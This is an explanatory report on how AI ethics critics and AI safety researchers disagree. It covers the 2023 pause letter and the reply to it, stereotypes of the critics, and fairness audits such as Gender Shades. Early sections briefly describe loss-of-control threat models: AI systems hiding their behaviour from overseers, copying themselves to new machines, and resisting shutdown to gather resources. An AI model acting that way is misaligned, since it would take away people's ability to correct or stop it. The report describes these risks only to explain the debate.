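# How far the critics of AI safety agree: fairness researchers, critical scholars, labour organisers and civil-rights advocates

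## The critics and their quarrel with AI safety research

Researchers and advocates in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including a future in which humans lose control of it. Those in AI ethics work on discrimination, accountability, labour, privacy and power in AI as companies and governments build and use it now. Some AI ethics researchers, trade unionists and civil-rights advocates object to the priorities of AI safety, or to the premises behind them. These critics come from at least five groups with different training and different people to answer to, though outsiders often treat them as a single group with the same beliefs.

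### The two fields and their terms

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics and AI safety both took their present form from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. Both also draw on older work in technology ethics, safety engineering, and science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make, use and give authority to science and technology. AI ethics has had two main conferences since 2018: the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and its researchers often publish their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

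The scope of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a broad sense, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from a narrow one, which covers only or mainly catastrophic risks from future systems. They prefer the broad sense, which includes research on biased algorithms or breaches of privacy, but find that people in the field often work with the narrow one. The critics' quarrel is with safety in the narrow sense, and many of them would count as safety researchers in the broad sense.

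An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not it endangers humanity's survival. For example, terrorists who made a biological weapon with an AI system's help might kill a great many people without destroying civilisation. A critic can therefore dismiss the prospect of extinction and still take the threat of a large cyberattack seriously.

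Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February of that year, concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as hiding their behaviour from overseers or copying themselves to new machines. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they could do damage. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also describes a passive kind of loss of control, in which people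 rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. Someone who doubts that AI systems will actively undermine human control could still fear this passive kind.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who has contributed mostly to the safety side, gives the usual argument for expecting trouble from advanced AI. The argument is that engineers can in principle build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, that they could do so in the not-too-distant future, and that the machine may put other ends ahead of human welfare unless they align its goals closely with human values. On this argument, almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, so it could come into conflict with people without any malice.

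A critic can reject any step of this argument, or accept every step and still object to the money and attention that AI safety receives because of it. Häggström considers this competition for money and attention the most salient feature of the conflict. The usual objection is the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Present harms are damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, wage loss or the wrongful denial of services.

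Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so longtermists have a strong reason to make preventing extinction a high priority. But people who reject longtermism can still worry that AI might kill people alive today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an oversimplification to say that all AI safety researchers are committed to a strong form of longtermism.

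Writers used to describe the two sets of concerns as "near-term" and "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that uncontrolled AI may do significant harm within a decade. The label "near-term" can also make a person sound short-sighted, while "long-term" can flatter. Häggström also wants to drop the terms, because many safety researchers now expect the decisive developments within years.

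### Attempts at reconciliation before 2023

The distraction claim is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made it in a 2016 New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings by Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than humans had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples were racism and sexism in the machine-learning systems that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see.

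Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophic risk, quoted that line a few months later in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and answered that nobody had to choose. He proposed work that would serve both sides: norms that reward AI for its benefit to society, technical research on avoiding harmful side effects, and government policy. His strongest example was side effects. He argued that an armed drone that must hit terrorists and spare civilians poses a version of the same unsolved problem as a future superintelligence that must trade shares without attacking anyone. In a later paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that it was more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who develop it for the good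 of society.

The best-known attempt to bridge the two camps is a two-page comment by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They called the perceived split a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the distant future should care about present issues, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people settle on now could shape long-term outcomes. Those who work on present issues could in turn use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it.

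These proposals argued that the problems are connected, so the people who study them should cooperate. That argument addresses the objection that the other side has picked the wrong topic. It does much less to address objections to who funds the other side, whose vision of the future it serves, or who gets to decide what counts as a risk. Objections of this second kind became prominent in 2023.

### The pause letter and the reply

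In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute's page is dated 22 March, but the critics who replied gave the publication date as 28 March. The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures.

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not ask for a halt to all AI development, and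 the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that systems already on the market could stay in use.

The list of measures for governments is less famous. It included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. It also included auditing and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The signatories' reasons were just as mixed. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether humans should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation.

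The letter's first footnote listed twelve works in support of the claim that AI can pose profound risks. They included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (under a pseudonym). "Stochastic Parrots" criticised the race towards ever larger language models, which it described as stringing words together by statistical pattern without any grasp of meaning.

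On 31 March the four replied in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), which Gebru founded. They agreed with the letter on watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, and on keeping such decisions out of the hands of "unelected tech leaders", but rejected the rest. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that steered public debate towards imagined risks, the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". The hype, they said, also led people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT and to blame the machine for what its builders had done. They named three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data for the profit of a few firms, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

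The four wanted companies to be required to disclose when media are synthetic and to document their training data and model architectures. They wanted builders to be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected by AI systems to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. The letter called for giving society time to adapt to AI, but the four rejected the premise that society should be the one to adapt.

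The two lists of demands overlap more than their tone suggests. Both include watermarking and some form of developer liability, and both rest on the view that companies should not settle these questions alone. The critics' charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since propaganda, jobs and liability all appear in it. But the signatories treated most of these as future concerns and wrote nothing about data theft, the workers behind the systems, or discrimination. The four critics took no clear position on the pause itself, though they objected that the letter left people only a choice of "how fast to run". They called digital minds imaginary and the risks hypothetical, but did not claim that AGI is impossible.

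Mitchell, one of the four, also told Reuters (2023) that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose paper on current AI as an existential risk factor was also in the footnote, shared the concern with existential risk but said, in comments PC Gamer (2023) picked up from Reuters, that AI need not reach human level to make such risks worse.

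In May, industry leaders and researchers followed with a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction (Goudarzi, 2023), and the objections multiplied. Sætra and Danaher (2023) call the list of experts who attacked the two texts "very long" and name Gebru, Bender, Safiya Umoja Noble, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji. These five include a linguist, a scholar of race and search engines, a former organiser of staff protests at Google and a computer scientist who audits algorithms.

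### Five groups of critics

Machine-learning fairness researchers measure how automated systems treat different groups and look for ways to reduce the disparities. Critical theorists and STS scholars study AI as the product of institutions, money and history, and ask who has the authority to define its risks. Labour organisers speak for workers whom AI replaces or monitors, and for those paid little to help train it. Civil-rights lawyers and advocates use the law and public campaigns against discriminatory or unaccountable systems in policing, hiring, housing and public services. A fifth group, which includes Dori-Hacohen, shares many of these complaints but accepts part of the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

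This report applies the five names to works and statements, not to people. Gebru wrote a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite as an example of research on algorithmic bias, and it belongs with the fairness researchers. Her 2024 paper with Émile Torres, which links the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, belongs with critical theory. If everything she has written counted for every group she has worked in, fairness researchers and critical theorists would appear to agree about longtermism merely because one person writes as both. The report also classifies individual statements, because the 2023 reply makes claims about labour, ideology and corporate accountability within a page. This method shows only what people have put in writing, not their private opinions. A study of error rates in face recognition contains no view on extinction, so it counts as neither agreement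 nor dissent on that question.

Distinguishing the critics from one another matters because people act on the belief that they form a single camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that stories such as "AI ethics researchers deny AI's capabilities" make it harder to agree on priorities and raise the risk of ill-informed policy. Commentators usually base such stories, including the eight beliefs that outsiders commonly attribute to the critics, on a few prominent texts that may not represent other critics. A union that bargains over automation may have good reason to take the technology's abilities seriously, and a lawyer who challenges a hiring algorithm needs no opinion on longtermism. A safety researcher who expects either of them to repeat the 2023 reply will prepare for the wrong argument and may overlook a possible ally.

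Drawing on research on political conflict, Bristow and colleagues add that when opinions fall into two exclusive blocs, people stereotype easily and overlook those with mixed views, who could explain each side to the other. In *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (May 2023), the ethicist Wendell Wallach saw a more immediate harm, that vested interests find it easier to dismiss ethical considerations altogether when AI ethics looks divided.

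## The beliefs outsiders attribute to the critics

Outsiders who describe the critics usually attribute some of the same eight beliefs to them. Seven appear in a 2024 paper by Bristow and colleagues, which describes a stereotype of AI ethics in order to argue against it. The other, belief 4, comes from journalists and safety researchers, who also repeat several of the seven.

1. Present harms come first. In the stereotype, AI ethics "cares mainly about social harms". Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, likewise describe a faction "focused on the here and now".
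2. The roots of those harms are social, not technical. In the stereotype, AI ethics "regards the root of the problems as social in nature".
3. AI is much less capable than companies claim. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, described a camp of critics who hold that AI "is fake and sucks".
4. AGI is impossible or an incoherent goal. Newton comes close when he attributes to the same camp the conclusion that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is "unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever". Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among sceptics' objections. Neither phrase covers the other half of the belief, that the goal is incoherent.
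5. Loss of control is a negligible risk. Bristow and colleagues write, in their own voice and not as part of the stereotype, that people in AI ethics think it "of negligible probability, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future".
6. Talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves companies. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), critics argue that a focus on existential risk "diverts finite resources" from harms already happening. Bristow and colleagues add the accusation that it helps "recruit for corporations who actively perpetrate those harms".
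7. AI safety rests on an objectionable ideology. Bristow and colleagues report critics' concern about "a flawed ideology at the core" of safety research.
8. Companies can and must answer for what they build. In the stereotype, people who develop AI "should bear responsibility and accountability for the technology they build".

A person can hold one of these beliefs without holding the others. Beliefs 3, 4 and 5 concern what machines can do, now or later, while 1 and 8 concern what people should do about them. For example, someone may want companies to be accountable for their products because she expects those products to become very powerful, an expectation that contradicts belief 3.

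Not all eight beliefs are unique to the critics. Bristow and colleagues themselves argue that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. They say it makes the companies' products look powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and lets executives call for regulation of hypothetical systems while existing ones escape it. They also say that people on both sides think companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously. Half of belief 6 and much of belief 8 would therefore not distinguish critics from safety researchers.

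### The stereotype and the case against it

Bristow and colleagues capitalise "Ethics" and "Alignment" when they mean the stereotypes. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want. They advise readers who are short of time to skip the stereotypes and go straight to the debunking. In a summary published in conference proceedings, they say they drew "heavily on grey literature", such as press articles, personal blogs and social media posts. They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot always check who made a given accusation. This kind of evidence can show what people in each camp accuse the other of, but not how many people hold the views attributed to them.

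Bristow and colleagues argue against the stereotype mostly by pointing to the variety of people's views. They list nine questions on which people who work on AI disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether generative AI is a real step change, and whether open-source models will pose a significant risk. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 512 combinations, and the two stereotypes account for two of them. Answers do tend to go together, as Bristow and colleagues acknowledge, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. For example, a researcher can doubt that intelligence can be measured and still regard current models as a major advance.

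The division into two camps leaves out some groups. Bristow and colleagues mention accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, as well as open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and people outside the rich countries. The camps also don't match political divisions, since the left and right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

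They accept part of the picture, however. They call the two camps' estimates of the risk of out-of-control AI "arguably one of the root differences" between them, and here they attribute belief 5 to AI ethics without citing anyone. They think this disagreement contributes to the quarrels over urgency, money, regulation and good faith. They add that the camps' values would differ even if their estimates matched. Safety researchers tend towards a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. A critic can therefore put present harms first for reasons unrelated to the likelihood of catastrophe.

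### Newton's two camps and Riley's nine groups

Newton wrote his essay after the Curve, a conference in Berkeley that brought together engineers, safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government. He was struck by how much "external critics", who write about AI on social networks and in newsletters, differed from "internal critics", who build it or study it. He associated the external critics with the view that AI is fake and sucks, and the internal critics with the view, which he shared, that it is real and dangerous.

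He then reconstructed the external critics' reasoning. In his account, they believe that large language models cannot become superintelligent because they predict text without understanding it. They also believe that making the models bigger brings diminishing returns, that the limits are permanent, and that Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment. He drew the conclusion about superintelligence from this reasoning, and he called that conclusion "rarely stated".

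Newton offered plenty of evidence that AI is real, including ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's spending plans and a file of useful applications that grew by one or two items a week. He offered much less evidence about what the critics believe. The only critic he discussed, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, rejects the conclusion attributed to the camp. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", and reported that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive, though probably not from generative AI alone.

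The division into two camps also combines doubts about a technical method with doubts about a business model, and implies that people with either doubt underrate the danger. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called this a "false dichotomy" and pointed out that sceptics tend to document AI's risks. Karpf's position in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, "AI is real ...", fits neither camp.

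The most detailed answer came a week later from Benjamin Riley, a self-described AI sceptic who writes about education. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted the sceptics into at least nine groups and asked whether the members of each think that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the "neo-Luddite wing", commentators such as the journalist Ed Zitron. He gave Marcus a separate category because Marcus fits several of the others. When Riley pressed Newton to name more sceptics, Newton named only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI.

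Riley's "DAIR wing" consists of Gebru, Bender and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College, and it comes closest to the critics who replied to the pause letter. He wrote that they "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake" and that they see its power, and that of its builders, as significant and dangerous. This is compatible with Bender later co-writing a book called *The AI Con*, because a system can do a great deal of damage when companies use it for tasks it does badly. Newton's scheme leaves out critics who believe both that AI performs poorly and that it is dangerous.

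Riley drew on two years of knowing fellow sceptics, and stressed that he was describing the movement as he perceived it. The programmer Simon Willison, whom he listed among the "Technical AI Skeptics", wrote that the label "sounds right to me". Riley left out sceptics concerned with privacy, law enforcement and economics, among other subjects, and had no group for trade unionists or civil-rights lawyers. He also sorted people by their objections to AI, and people can object to AI without objecting to AI safety research.

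### Factions, deniers and the left

Other outsiders classified people for other purposes. An early example, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), sorted them mainly by topic, with teams working on privacy and bias on one side and those working on the alignment of more powerful systems on the other. The topic someone works on is weak evidence of what they believe about other subjects.

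In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders divided the field into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The warriors frame AI as a matter of national security and competition with China. The reformers include Safiya Umoja Noble, Joy Buolamwini, Cathy O'Neil and Gebru, and the category combines researchers who measure discrimination with campaigners against hate speech and online misinformation. Schneier and Sanders based these categories on the public language of well-known people. They observed that many leading reformers are women, people of color or L.G.B.T.Q., but admitted that they had no census. They were sympathetic to the reformers and attributed fairly little to them: beliefs 1 and 2, and resistance to the doomsayers' focus on the distant future. They did not say that reformers think AI is weak or that loss of control is impossible.

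Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, attributed far more. Borrowing from descriptions of climate denial, he defined "AI risk denial" as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He listed 35 objections under six headings, drawing on published articles, talks and blog posts, and explained the sceptics' views by causes such as lack of expertise, ignorance of the literature and conflicts of interest. His evidence for the consensus was thinner, consisting largely of open letters and industry coalitions. He also conceded that the evidence for risk from future superintelligent systems is weaker, so he reserved "denial" for people who reject risks from existing systems and called doubt about future ones "skepticism".

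Yampolskiy counts discrimination and loss of privacy as AI risks, and critics in AI ethics complain that others neglect these risks. By that standard, most of these critics are the opposite of deniers. Yet he lists a preference for "Short Term AI Concerns" over the safety of AGI among the sceptics' objections. His category of AI risk scepticism therefore includes researchers who think superintelligence impossible, executives who dislike regulation and people who would spend the money on something more urgent.

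Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with the resources available, have also described AI ethics in their own online forum. One contributor claimed that people in the field expect AGI to be more than 50 to 100 years away, but later withdrew the comment. Another thought the field was separated from AI safety mostly by social circles, and that their philosophical differences were not enough to explain the division. A third put academic philosophers competing for money and attention on one side and the people around Gebru on the other, and rated Gebru's circle as more technically able. The evidence was mostly lists of prominent researchers and memories of hostile posts on X. One participant wished somebody would plot researchers' beliefs properly, because it is easy to extrapolate from a few examples.

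The broadest recent claim is about the whole political left. In early 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, that left-wing intellectuals had settled on the view that language models are glorified autocomplete. He quoted four magazines, a podcast host, the writer Cory Doctorow and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes, and traced the view to Bender. Like Yampolskiy, he compared it with climate denial.

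Kagan-Kans noted exceptions, including Bernie Sanders, who warns about AI's dangers, and the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who does not share the autocomplete view. He also recognised that Bender's position is a philosophical one about meaning, and that people who repeat it mistake it for a measurement of what the systems can do. His headline claim still combines the view about meaning with the one about capability.

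Other observers disagreed about whether the left had a common view at all. A columnist writing in The New York Times the same year, in *The left need sharper AI politics*, saw only "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme". Catherine Bracy, a progressive writer, accepted part of the criticism in *The Critics are Right* and urged progressives to settle on a consistent position.

### How attribution goes wrong

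Newton and Kagan-Kans both relied on the best-known critics. Kagan-Kans was criticised in a reply on the website Aftermath for analysing mainly academics, and Bender in particular. Critics become well known partly by stating strong views on the questions that interest journalists, so strong views will be more common among them than in the field as a whole.

A famous critic can still be representative, though. The blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, considers the charitable reading of "Stochastic Parrots" as a claim about one way of training models, but objects that people use the argument as a "general-purpose dismissal" of language models. It is fair to attribute a famous critic's claim to people who repeat it, but not to colleagues who don't.

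Outsiders also treat silence as denial. According to Yampolskiy, denial of AI risk is "frequently implicit", as when people accept the science but fail to act on it. By that standard, nearly everyone who works on something else would be in denial. Newton's "rarely stated conclusion" has a similar weakness, because he supplied the conclusion himself and then argued with people for holding it. Silence can be informative when a writer had good reason to speak. If an author sets out to survey every serious risk from AI and leaves out loss of control, readers may reasonably suspect that she doesn't consider it a serious risk, but they can't infer the same from a lawyer's brief about a tenant-screening program.

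The remaining error is to infer from critics' priorities whether they think the problem is real. Yampolskiy himself quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who distinguishes people who deny that the problem is real from those who accept that it is but say other things matter more. Outsiders easily miss this distinction when someone argues for prioritising present harms.

An advocate who says "We should regulate hiring algorithms first" need not think loss of control is impossible, though a safety researcher may conclude that she does. Suppose she is comparing the expected benefits of two laws. The expected benefit of a law passed now to prevent a loss-of-control disaster is the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of the risk the law would remove. The benefit of a hiring law is the harm hiring algorithms already do, multiplied by the share of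 that harm the law would remove. The hiring law can have the larger benefit even if the probability of disaster is above zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hiring algorithms do 1 unit of harm and a law would halve it, for a benefit of 0.5. The advocate puts the chance of a loss-of-control disaster at 10 percent and its harm at 1,000 units, but thinks nobody yet knows how to write a law that would remove more than a thousandth of the risk. The expected benefit of trying is at most 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000, or 0.1, so she would regulate hiring first, although she sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If she came to think the law would remove a hundredth of the risk, its expected benefit would rise to 1 and she would reverse the order, with no change in her estimate of the danger.

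A longtermist could reasonably reply that *H* is so large that it outweighs any present harm unless *p* or *r* is tiny, so the advocate must think that one of them is. But the advocate may not be a longtermist. She may believe that the state owes a remedy to people it is failing now, or she may work for an organisation whose remit is employment law. Her statement is weak evidence that she doubts the danger, since people who think loss of control impossible probably say such things more often than people who fear it, though someone who thinks it impossible might also see no need to regulate hiring algorithms. A researcher would have to ask her to learn her actual estimate.

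### What critics attribute to AI safety

Critics, too, treat their opponents as a bloc. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype in which AI safety researchers care mainly about extinction, see the problem as technical, accept the hype about AI, regard much of its future as beyond anyone's control, and are motivated by effective altruism and longtermism. Some critics go further and trace the whole field to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL, although Bristow and colleagues note that these critics say they are unsure how many AI developers and researchers endorse it.

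Schneier and Sanders made the same kind of mistake about AI safety that others make about its critics. They equated "the A.I. safety people" with the doomsayers, named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, and within a few paragraphs were discussing Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, and Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children. Although they wrote that only "some in this group" are longtermists, a reader could conclude that a scientist who fears losing control of AI probably shares Musk's politics.

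Safety researchers disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides the field into Camp A and Camp B, and Camp B wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, at least for now. One commenter on the post put the campaign groups ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI firmly in Camp B and wrote that the two camps are "trying to do very different things". Belief 6 fits Camp B badly, since its members want to stop the leading AI companies from building what those companies say they are trying to build.

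## Machine-learning fairness researchers

Machine-learning fairness researchers check whether systems that companies and government agencies already use make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and ask what harm those mistakes do. They call such a check an audit when outsiders do it. Researchers who spend their careers comparing vendors' claims with records will want the same kind of evidence from a safety researcher who warns that future systems may escape human control. Most of the evidence they have seen concerns systems that fail at much simpler things.

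A single accuracy figure can hide large differences in error rates between groups. Suppose a state agency uses a program to detect fraud among 1,000 people who claim unemployment benefit, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The program misclassifies 27 people in group A, or 3 percent, and 30 people in group B, or 30 percent. It is wrong about 57 people in all, so the vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.3 percent, although members of group B are ten times as likely to be misclassified. The vendor could raise that figure to 97 percent by removing every error in group A, without reducing the errors in group B.

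Fairness researchers also distinguish false positives, such as accusing an honest claimant of fraud, from false negatives, such as missing a fraudulent claim. If a program makes 30 errors in each of two equally sized groups, but 25 are false accusations in one group and only 5 in the other, it treats the groups very differently.

### Gender Shades and its sequel

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, applied this reasoning to commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They began with two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other, so a product could score well on either and still do badly on darker faces.

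So they built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because, taken together, their people cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These were the error rates, in percent:

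| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3 percent of the people in the test but accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of the errors. Worse photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members' skin tones varied most. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product misclassified only darker-skinned women there. Skin tone alone can't explain the errors, since Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data may have contained too few of the facial shapes or styles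 of presentation common among darker-skinned women.

The study tested only whether software could tell men from women, using those two labels. It did not test whether software could identify a suspect, which is what police use face recognition for. The figures also describe products from 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) re-audited the same three companies and found that all of them had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. On the same test, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 percent of darker women, respectively.

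This is good evidence that publishing a named company's error rates can change its product. It is not proof, because there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving too. It still set a standard for fairness researchers, who could name a product, publish its error rates, and check later whether they had changed. No one can audit a catastrophe that has not happened, so work on existential risk looks weak by this standard.

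### Harm from systems that do not work

Deborah Raji, who worked on the second audit, later turned this demand for evidence into a general argument. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics of AI skip the basic question of whether a system works at all. It uses cases like that of Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy after a Michigan program called MIDAS falsely accused him of unemployment fraud. MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, and the state took two years to clear Russell.

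According to Raji and colleagues, most debate about AI assumes that it works. Companies have an obvious reason to encourage this assumption, but critics make it too when they worry about machines that manipulate voters or predict people's behaviour perfectly. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. The assumption affects what regulators have to decide, because they must weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, whereas a product that doesn't work has little benefit to weigh and should not be on the market. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive.

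To show the range of failures, they took a database of more than 800 AI controversies compiled by journalists and kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. In some of the cases they describe, no program could have done the job, as with software that claims to read criminality from a face. In others the engineering was poor. Idaho, for example, set limits on disabled people's Medicaid support with a formula built from historical records, after errors forced the state to throw out two thirds of them. Some systems failed in use, as when police in Las Vegas ran face searches with photographs that their own records called "non-suitable". Some sellers exaggerated or lied. The start-up ScaleFactor offered software to replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

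A database of controversies contains failures by design, so these cases cannot show what share of deployed AI fails. They do show that the failures are varied and that institutions often keep using a system despite them. The Educational Testing Service, an American organisation, used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken in Britain and classed 97 percent of the tests as suspicious. The Home Office then began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results.

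Raji and colleagues then extended the argument to AI safety. They called the fear that an AI agent could become too intelligent for people to control "extremely premature". In their view, people who fear badly chosen goals assume that the industry can already get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal, and that the only remaining difficulty is choosing the right one.

This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. Many safety researchers fear something close to the opposite, that developers won't be able to give a system the goals they intend, but that the system will still be good enough at other things to do damage. A program can be unreliable at the job its maker sold it for but good at finding security holes. The paper also appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and its evidence comes mostly from products such as benefit formulas, tenant screening and face matching, which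 are a poor guide to the abilities of a general-purpose language model.

"Premature" is also a judgement about a particular time. Raji and colleagues thought some fears, including fears about safety, were ahead of the technology, but they described those fears as legitimate. Of the eight beliefs, they clearly held that AI is less capable than companies claim (3), and in 2022 they regarded loss of control as a remote concern (5). But an argument based on poor performance weakens as performance improves, so people who accept it should be willing to change their minds. Someone who thinks AGI is an incoherent goal (4) has no such reason to reconsider.

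### Safety as an engineering discipline

Fairness researchers who doubt the forecasts of AI safety may still want its methods to succeed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied a founding document of the field to real accidents. They wrote the paper for a workshop while at New York University's AI Now Institute, and it cites nothing later than 2020, so it probably predates the functionality argument.

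The founding document was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results, and it sorted accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. Raji and Dobbe chose three of the paper's problems and looked for a real case of each.

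Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. Self-driving car companies face it whenever they collect data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator meant to supervise it was looking at a phone. Safety researchers had already studied the problem of an absent supervisor, and a possible technical fix was some form of back-up oversight. Uber already had a form of this, because managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip, but they "rarely did so". The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

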